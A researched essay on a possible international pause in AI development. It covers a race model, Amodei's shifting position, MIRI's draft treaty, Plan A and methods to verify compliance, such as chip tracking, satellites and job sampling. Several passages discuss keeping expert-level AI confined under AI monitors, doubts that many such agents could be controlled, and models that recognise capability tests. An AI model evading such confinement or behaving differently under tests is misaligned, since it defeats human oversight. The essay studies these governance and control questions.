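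Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The *e* stands for enmity, and it is 0 if teams do not mind who wins and 1 if they think another team's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

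If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each does best by choosing

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

up to a maximum of 1. At this level, the extra chance of winning that a team would get from cutting safety a little further is just outweighed by the extra danger. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster, three run about 67% and five run 80%. If two teams are only half as hostile, they both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

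If the two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, the average risk rises from 50% to about 67%. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to stay in the race, which pressures the stronger team to take risks too. Adding another team usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when enmity is low and teams know their own capability, because the winner is then likely to be more capable and can take more safety precautions.

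When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This supports the critics, because a one-sided pause shrinks Δ and leaves the leader less room for caution once development restarts. It also helps the supporters' case, because lowering *e* can increase caution as much as lengthening the lead does. Governments might lower *e*, for example, by agreeing to share the benefits of superintelligence.

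The model leaves out agreements between teams, the possibility that matters most to supporters of a pause. Each team chooses once, on its own. The model explains why a race can push sensible people into cutting corners, but it cannot be used to predict whether a treaty would hold.

### When a one-sided pause is still worth it

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if the leader carries on, 15% if it pauses and still gets there first, and 40% if the pause lets the rival get there first. For the leader's citizens, a safe outcome is worth 1 under the leader but only 0.5 under the rival, perhaps because they would live under a foreign power's rules. A catastrophe is worth 0.

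Carrying on is then worth 0.70. A pause that keeps the lead is worth 0.85, and one that loses it is worth 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. If *q* is the chance that the pause hands over the lead, pausing is better when

0.85 × (1 − *q*) + 0.30 × *q* > 0.70,

which is true for any *q* below about 27%. The limit moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Pausing is better if the chance of handing over the lead is below |
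|---|---|
| As above | 27% |
| The pause cuts the risk only to 25% | 11% |
| A safe outcome under the rival is worth 90% as much | 48% |
| The risk is 60% without a pause, 30% with one and 70% if the rival is first | 55% |
| The rival has a 20% chance of getting there first even without a pause | 42% |

Critics think a pause would reduce the risk only slightly and that an authoritarian victory would itself be a disaster, which lowers the limit. Supporters believe the risk is high, that more time would reduce it a lot, and that a misaligned superintelligence would be about equally bad whoever built it. Two people could therefore agree about China's progress and still reach opposite conclusions about a pause.

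They would also need to agree on how long the pause lasts. In the earlier example, a three-month pause would leave the leader several months ahead, so *q* might be quite low. With a year-long pause, *q* would be high. But a shorter pause also improves safety less, so they would have to consider both safety and the lead when choosing the length.

### How Amodei's position changed

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies held back, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could not see how to persuade them to stop without any real means of enforcement. He thought a slight moderation was possible if the democracies denied authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, then used the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully.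 He thought this could work for a few years at most, because those countries would eventually make their own chips.

By September, Anthropic's CEO wanted a slower pace and argued that a coordinated slowdown would let the United States keep its lead. At the end of November he still rejected a pause. On 6 December he wrote on X that the United States should not pause unless China joined a global pause. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances of China joining "very low" but adding that "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the pause would have to be verifiable.

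Amodei considered a global slowdown more realistic than a global pause. In this scenario, democracies restrain China with security measures and export controls, and China limits its own development because powerful AI threatens the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted an agreement to halt could last.

Amodei opposed a one-sided American pause throughout the year, but he came to think that slowing down was worth some sacrifice and that an agreement with China was worth attempting. In January, he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop. This change makes less practical difference if the chances of an agreement are as low as he thinks. His position also suits Anthropic, which would lose business in a pause, though that does not make his argument wrong. Still, he has accepted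 some disadvantage from slowing down alone, since Anthropic delayed training by six weeks in a race where, by his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What a lead is good for

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what a lead would achieve. A slightly better model would not obviously lead to military domination, because factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is unclear whether the United States would still control it.

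This is a good objection to racing, because a developer that cannot control its superintelligence gains nothing by building it first. But it supports a pause by both sides better than a pause by one, because if the rival builds an uncontrollable AI after the leader stops, the leader's restraint will only have delayed the catastrophe.

Others doubt that the United States would lose much by slowing down. *America First* asks whether the country could set the pace of AI progress alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. That may be true of the best models, but a rival eight months behind could match them within about a year of an American halt, even if it progressed more slowly than the United States had. The suggestion is more convincing for a slowdown of a few weeks or months.

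Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a narrower claim, that safety measures would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". Better security is a plausible example, because it may slow a company slightly but also makes its models harder to steal, which could lengthen the lead. The argument works for testing and security rules, but it does not show that a year-long halt would have little effect on the lead.

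A company or country can also use its lead to make time for safety work, as Amodei proposed in January. One that is eight months ahead could pause for four months and still be first. If it never uses any of its lead this way, the lead does not improve safety, and the argument that careful developers need to stay ahead is much weaker.

Eight months is not enough for anyone's plan. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer, which is why he also wants export controls and an understanding with China. Lifland considers many years necessary, far more than the American lead, so he thinks international coordination is probably required. His group's plan to pause first and then negotiate is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious. On the illustrative figures, the negotiators would have a little over eleven months before the lead was gone, and American officials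 would probably lose their nerve well before then.

### Companies and countries

A race between companies is easier to stop than a race between countries. A company that is three months ahead of its American competitors and pauses alone could lose its lead in about three months, whatever China does. But a government can pass a law that makes all of them slow down equally, so that none loses ground to the others. Amodei argued in January that the democracies could handle rivalry between their own companies in roughly this way, with industry standards and regulation under a common legal framework.

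The same pressure exists inside China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to surpass him in his speciality within about a year. He continues his work because he believes that if he held back, other companies' models would still advance and end his career anyway. In a pause, the Chinese government would have more companies to restrain than the US government. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

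No higher authority governs the United States and China. According to an essay in Lawfare, many officials and strategists also believe that the winner of the AI race would gain such military dominance that second place "could mean annihilation" in a war. The essay argues that the race is misguided, as past arms races were, but a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to stop just because stopping would be better for everyone.

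Competition with China is a weak argument against rules that delay American developers only slightly, though politicians and companies sometimes use it against any rule that causes delay. A law that delayed every American company by two weeks would not change their positions relative to each other, and would take at most two weeks off a lead over China of about eight months. A year-long pause would put the whole lead at risk, so it makes sense only if China stops too, or if continuing is so dangerous that losing the lead hardly matters.

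## What an international halt or slowdown would forbid and allow

If China is to stop too, the US and Chinese governments have to agree on exactly what their companies may no longer do. Two groups have made detailed proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would halt the development of more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project would halt it briefly, then let it continue at a speed the two countries set together.

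### MIRI's limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Countries that join would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it, the draft limits how much computation any run may use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

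| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. One of them, DeepSeek's V3, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation by the time a treaty takes effect. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, so navies had to scrap ships.

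For a training run between the two thresholds, a company would hand over its code, data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only methods from an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body could order the company to stop.

The lower threshold is meant to leave hobbyists and small laboratories alone. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

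### Chips, research and what stays legal

The draft sets the limit for unmonitored hardware at the same 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than that and bring it into a declared facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and could cap yearly production to stop any country stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty.

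Scher and colleagues admit that the 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce. They think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

The draft also bans some research. Its authors call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no way around it, because AI improves through both chips and algorithms, and a treaty that limited only chips would let algorithms keep improving. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training a model across many small, scattered sites, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

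Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. This distinction may be hard to apply. A training method invented for a drug-discovery model might work just as well for a chatbot, and officials would have to decide whether its inventor could publish it.

The draft would stop general-purpose models from getting much better, but people could keep using existing models such as ChatGPT, and companies could keep selling them. Developers of self-driving cars or medical software could also get permission for a training run above the upper limit.

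The decision to leave existing models running now looks weaker than the rest of the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors would mainly need to watch for new training. They did warn that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited. A little over a year later, METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. People could presumably use existing models to do some of the prohibited research, so a treaty signed now would need much firmer rules on how those models may be used.

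### Who would run the treaty

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to consent to every decision. A technical body under a director-general would propose changes to the thresholds and decide which research to restrict. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

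This gives each of the two powers a strong reason to join, since neither could be outvoted, but it also means either could block a tighter limit when one was needed. Other countries would have less say, but they could buy AI chips legally only by joining. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it has with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

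Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once, so they propose a staged start in which countries first exchange information and build confidence, then add restrictions as political support grows. Countries could also bring their chips under the agreement in stages, for example starting with data centres that have over 100,000 H100s in the first ten days, then those with over 10,000 in the next thirty. Scher and colleagues note that this would give a dishonest government more time to hide the rest of its chips.

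They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race creates more. They call their numbers guesses. They think the agreement would work if governments adopted it soon, but are less sure it would work later, because it depends on dangerous AI continuing to need large numbers of chips.

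### Plan A's timetable

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its proposal, Plan A, as a year-by-year story. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American government makes good choices throughout, while other governments follow their own interests. In the announcement post, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that Plan A's deal delays superintelligence by ten years, since it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

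- **2029:** The United States and China make a deal and declare their chips. All countries temporarily stop new training runs while negotiators settle the rules and engineers prepare the monitoring equipment.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies start training again in monitored data centres, below a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
- **Mid-2030s:** The ceiling stops rising at about the level of top human experts. Enormous numbers of AI workers at that level spend several years on alignment research.
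- **Around 2040:** Once researchers are very confident that the AI is aligned, governments give it control of a few critical matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The pause at expert level can continue if nobody has solved alignment by 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, describes the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

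Most people would not experience this as a slowdown. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the government pays every citizen a dividend. Many readers find these the least believable parts of the plan, but its rules for AI development do not depend on growth being that fast.

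### Why Plan A does not simply stop

Alexander (2026), *Introducing Plan A*, gives the clearest reasons for continuing AI development at all. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the plan's text, thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Another danger is a secret project. Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so anyone with university-grade hardware may eventually be able to train a dangerous model. Alexander concludes that governments have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal.

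*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's advice to prefer a full halt, called Plan S, if the deal seems stable and if building more capable models early on would be risky or of little help to safety research. But the plan also suggests that even a well-run halt would probably collapse within about a decade.

They are hardly more confident in their own deal. In the comments on Mowshowitz (2026), *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply on the team's behalf gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040. If that risk were spread evenly over the eleven years from 2029, it would be about 6% a year, and a thirty-year agreement would have only about a 15% chance of surviving. A simpler treaty might last longer than Plan A, or governments might tire of it sooner because it allows them less. Still, a plan that needs thirty years of cooperation carries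 considerable risk, and MIRI's probably needs that long.

MIRI could answer that Plan A takes its risk at a more dangerous point. The plan deliberately builds AI as capable as the best human experts before anyone knows how to align it reliably, and depends on keeping it confined. In the scenario, data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, and AI models from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Mitchell Porter, a reader of Mowshowitz's survey, doubted that millions of such agents could work for years without producing superintelligence. The reply was that legal research would be closely regulated and in full view. Porter answered that people would lose control of so many highly intelligent agents however strict the rules were. His objection is hard to dismiss, because seeing how a company trained a model does not guarantee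 that anyone can control it.

Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. He called the plan "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but thought every alternative was worse. The authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Alexander calls it "our best hope to do something actually good", though he also describes its middle chapters as a pleasant fantasy. He reports that Kokotajlo wanted it to serve as a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome.

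### Open research and the reward for defecting

MIRI's design would make it illegal to publish better ways of training general-purpose models, while Plan A would make it compulsory. Under Plan A's "total research transparency", companies would have to reveal their training code, model designs and experimental results, and let outsiders run the same experiments as their own staff. Customers' conversations would stay private. Model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, would also stay private, because a secret project could use them if they were stolen or published, and anyone who had them could remove the safeguards.

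Because the leaders' methods are public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with them. This is intended to reduce the risk that one or two companies control all of the most capable AI. Each government regulates its own companies, and everyone else can see whether it does so properly. No council like the one in MIRI's draft oversees the governments.

Openness is also meant to reduce the reward for racing. A company that finds a better training method today can keep it secret and profit from the lead. Under Plan A its competitors would learn the method too, so it would gain less by rushing ahead. It would gain even less by cutting corners, because rivals would be watching for violations. The plan has a further attraction for China, which is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

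This argument works better for companies than for governments. Openness would help a government with hidden chips, which could read everything other countries published and reveal nothing of its own, but the shortage of chips would hold it back. Plan A estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected by 2040. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about such projects.

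Even among companies, being first with a new method brings some advantage. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, another co-author, has accepted that regulation would have to account for most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress. Another commenter doubted that it could. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new set of training data. American officials suspect that the data has made models more capable, but by the time they raise the matter with India, European and American companies have copied it. He thought such regulation could at best halve the speed of algorithmic progress.

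In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains why evaluators would still like AI companies to do their research openly. When her team at METR studied the risks at several AI companies, it had to choose its questions in advance and justify each by its connection to misalignment. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. With open research, scientists could follow up on anything that looked strange, and it would be almost trivial to check whether companies were following a rule against a dangerous practice.

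But Cotra calls it "a very tall order". The US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give away their most valuable secrets, and would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which would be easier to get but leave more room for doubt. That seems the likelier outcome. It would also be easier to undo, because a government can lift a ban on publication later but can't take back methods that have already been published.

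### A company that wants a model ten times larger

Suppose a company trained its newest model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure for illustration, and now wants to use ten times as much.

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid the company's 10²⁷ FLOP run, which is a thousand times the limit. The company could not improve its existing model much either, because further training would be capped at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of what the model took to train. It could keep selling that model, and it could train a new one with up to a hundredth of the existing model's computation if both the American and Chinese inspectors agreed. Splitting the work between countries would not help, because each government would have to forbid the part on its own territory. If the company went ahead anyway, the treaty would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

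Under Plan A, the answer depends on when the company asks. In 2029 it would be no, because all new training would have stopped. In 2032 it may well be yes, since the plan's governments would rather progress came from larger training runs than from new algorithms, which are harder to control. The company would have to use a monitored data centre and keep the model below the current ceiling. It would also have to reveal how it trained the model, so a competitor in Shanghai could start on something similar. By 2036 the ceiling would no longer be rising, and the company would have to wait if the new model might surpass the best human experts.

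The company would therefore know before buying any chips whether MIRI's draft allowed its planned training run, whereas under Plan A it would be asking officials to judge a model that did not exist yet. MIRI would also prefer to limit capability, but its draft limits computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Under Plan A, governments would probably have to test the model repeatedly during training and stop the run if it came too close to the capability ceiling. Such testing would be difficult with models that can recognise a test.

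### How a fixed threshold loses force

A limit on computation has a different weakness, which is that researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a run of *C* FLOP would then achieve what

*C* × 3^*t*

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a company whose forbidden model needs 1,000 times the training limit at the start could legally train an equally capable model after about 6.3 years, when 3^*t* reaches 1,000. The limit on unmonitored chips would fail sooner. To give the same assurance after three years, that limit would have to be 27 times lower, which is less than one H100.

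This is the main argument for MIRI's research ban. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the company would have to wait about 26 years instead of six. A single discovery could still shorten that wait. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. The technical body could lower the thresholds in response if neither the United States nor China objected.

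The threefold figure may exaggerate how quickly a limit would erode, because many improvements help mostly in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with an older design. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to having 6 times as much computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 28 times as much at about 10¹⁷. Someone limited to small runs would gain less from such discoveries and might not make them at all. So a treaty that actually prevented large runs could somewhat slow the erosion of its own thresholds.

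Developers can also improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which is called inference scaling. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this could undermine rules based on training computation. A company might have a model work at length to produce excellent examples, then train a better model on them. Rules that counted only the training would miss most of the computation involved. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* concludes that inference scaling weakens thresholds based on training computation but doesn't completely break them.

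Better algorithms would not erode Plan A's ceiling in this way, since they would only let companies reach it with less computing power. But they would do the same for a secret project, so governments would have the same reason to fear progress in algorithms under Plan A as under MIRI's proposal. They would have fewer ways to stop it under Plan A, because everyone would be free to share ideas.

### A cap on data-centre capacity

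The investor Albert Wenger has proposed a simpler measure, a cap on new data-centre capacity. It would not forbid any particular model or any research. Enforcing it would require knowing how much capacity each country was building, and large data centres are hard to hide. Officials would not have to predict what a training run might produce or read anyone's code.

The company in the example could still train its larger model under such a cap, but only with chips it already had or could take from someone else. Suppose its last run used a fifth of its chips for three months. A run ten times larger would take 30 months on the same chips, or ten months if the company used three-fifths of its chips and served fewer customers. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the company would get the same benefit in about two years without a larger run. The cap would slow the company down, and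 would have the least effect on companies that already have the most chips.

The effect of a cap on data centre capacity would depend on whether governments defined capacity as electrical power or computing power. A cap in megawatts would be easy to check, but chips do more computation per unit of electricity each year. If their efficiency rose by 30% a year, a data centre that kept replacing its chips would double its compute in under three years without using more electricity. A cap on computing power would avoid this, but inspectors would have to count chips, as they would under MIRI's proposal.

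One clear advantage of a cap over Plan A is that it stops countries from accumulating compute during the slowdown. Under Plan A they would keep building data centres, and if the deal collapsed, they would start racing again with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has compared this overhang to dry tinder. Plan A tries to deal with it by putting new data centres where the rival power could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each side would destroy its own chips before letting the other have them. The arrangement is ingenious, but no government has tried anything like it, and it would have to work when relations were at their worst.

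One contributor to Plan A prefers a variant that severely limits the supply of compute but lets algorithms improve. He thinks that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Another commenter would also dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, which he thinks would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the deal failed. He trusts governments to control physical objects like chips and factories much more than he trusts them to control ideas. The authors reply that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then be far more powerful relative to everyone else. It would therefore be more important for inspectors to find any chips a government had hidden.

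## How breaches of a pause could be detected

To trust a pause, each government would need to know where the other's AI chips are, what those chips are doing, and whether anyone is secretly continuing banned research. Governments could start counting chips and watching large data centres almost at once. For now, they could check what the chips compute only by giving inspectors extensive access to AI companies, and nobody has a reliable way to detect research that needs just a few chips.

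Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed methods the United States and China might use to check each other's compliance. They assumed a cheating government would spend billions of dollars, and they wanted verification to make a forbidden training run take at least 100 times longer. Most of the technical methods needed years of development, but inspectors with physical access could often replace them. Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments with enough political will could probably verify an agreement even if they had to start very soon.

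### Tracking chips

AI chips are easiest to track when they are new, because few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, whenever it changed hands, and when it reached a declared data centre. These records would show whether any new chips had gone missing. The burden would fall mostly on a few manufacturers and chip owners. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up a registry in less than a year.

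Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China in general, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. But it had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings. It looked only for very large sites and relied on public information, so governments with sales records and owners' declarations should do much better.

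In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Smuggling makes the remainder hard to estimate. The think tank CNAS (2025) cites a Chinese start-up founder who guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100 chips, despite American export controls.

A chip could also help prove where it is. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This is one of the less intrusive methods, because it reveals only a rough location and nobody has to enter the building. Some of the technology already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that chips can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest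 security updates. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would withstand tampering by a determined government, and in late 2024 they expected a secure version to take at least two years.

### Looking for data centres from outside

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it needs so much electricity and cooling. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power and compute of the largest ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's site in Memphis, and found that the images did not always match what the companies had announced.

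Satellite imagery is the least intrusive method, and governments have used it to check compliance with arms treaties for decades. It can show that a site exists and roughly how big it is, but not what its chips are computing. Electricity records can support the evidence from images, although some factories use as much power as a data centre.

Estimates differ on how small a site satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if the sites that matter have more than 50,000 chips. If smaller sites matter too, they prefer to track the chips themselves.

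### How long a hidden training run would take

The importance of this difference depends on how much computation a treaty allows. A training run takes

time = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*),

where *C* is the computation it needs, *N* is the number of chips, *r* is each chip's top speed and *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The table assumes that it achieves 40% of this, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data.

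| Undeclared H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The lowest figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, is the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ as a possible initial ceiling. The highest, 10²⁶, is the size of the invented company's newest model in the earlier example.

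If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about what satellites can find, a site just too small to detect would need most of a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In that time an employee might reveal the site, or an auditor might notice the missing chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares combining methods in this way to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. But the same site could exceed MIRI's limit in three days. A treaty with a limit that low would have to rely on an accurate count of chips, because a search for buildings would come too late.

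Better algorithms would make hidden sites harder to find every year. At the threefold yearly improvement cited earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and the hidden site could train it in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as algorithms improve. Inspectors could still monitor declared sites and track new chips.

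A small percentage of missing chips can also be a large number of chips. Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, but the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000. Used together, that many H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. If they were all in one place, they would draw around 300 megawatts and be very hard to miss, which is one reason MIRI wants to ban research on training across scattered sites.

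If inspectors track every new chip, the number of hidden chips should not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to find hidden chips only once, when a country joins the agreement.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

The simplest way to check a declared data centre is to send inspectors, who can count the chips, install cameras and confirm that idle machines are switched off. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, goes much further. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, where they could question staff and read code, messages and records of compute use. None of this requires new technology, and companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors would see what a project was for as well as how much compute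 it used, so they could, for example, enforce a ban on AI models doing AI research unsupervised.

This is also the most intrusive method. The commentary argues that governments can already steal most of each other's AI secrets, so inspection would give away little more. That probably won't reassure many officials, because inspectors would receive nearly all of the secrets without having to work for each one. The commentary also points out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads in each other's bases. But an inspector who reads a company's code may learn how to build a better model, a risk that counting warheads didn't pose.

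Researchers are therefore looking for ways to check the chips' work without revealing it. One is to measure the chips' power use from moment to moment, since training a model and answering users' questions tend to produce different patterns. Scher and Thiergart thought a determined government could probably mislead inspectors who had only these measurements. The method would be more convincing if inspectors could read the code once and record the power pattern of approved work.

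Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, might exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but its outside connection would be too slow for it to join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the most effective options if governments needed something soon, because it uses mostly existing equipment. The limits might make it impractical to process images and video, and changes in how companies train models could make the limits less effective.

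A third approach relies on a company's own records. To enforce their compute cap, Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job its chips run. They concede that logs alone are not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error may be tolerable for a cap but would be too large for a ban, because 6% of a leading company's chips could complete a forbidden training run.

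Inspectors can check a company's log by rerunning a few randomly chosen jobs in a secure facility. If the results match, the company probably described those jobs correctly. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes attaching devices to a data centre's network cables to produce a short digital fingerprint of everything that passes through. The company keeps the data, and the other government gets only the fingerprints. If the company later handed over altered data, it would not match the fingerprints.

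Such checks can be rare and still work. Suppose inspectors re-run one job in every 1,000 and a forbidden project consists of 3,000 jobs. The chance that they pick at least one of them is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Cankaya's plan is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method but leaves the problem of undeclared chips entirely to others. Sampling cannot detect forbidden jobs that run in places inspectors do not know about.

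The most ambitious idea is to build the controls into the hardware. Engineers would put a secure processor beside each AI chip and seal both in a box that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does, or stop it from working without a current licence from an international regulator. Inspectors would need access to fit the boxes, but much less access afterwards. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version that only reported a chip's location would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

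The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools for checking what the chips are computing were still not ready to deploy by December 2026. He says he is not an expert, but other estimates are similar. In July, *Introducing Plan A* estimated that the necessary monitoring technology was one to two years away. According to an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

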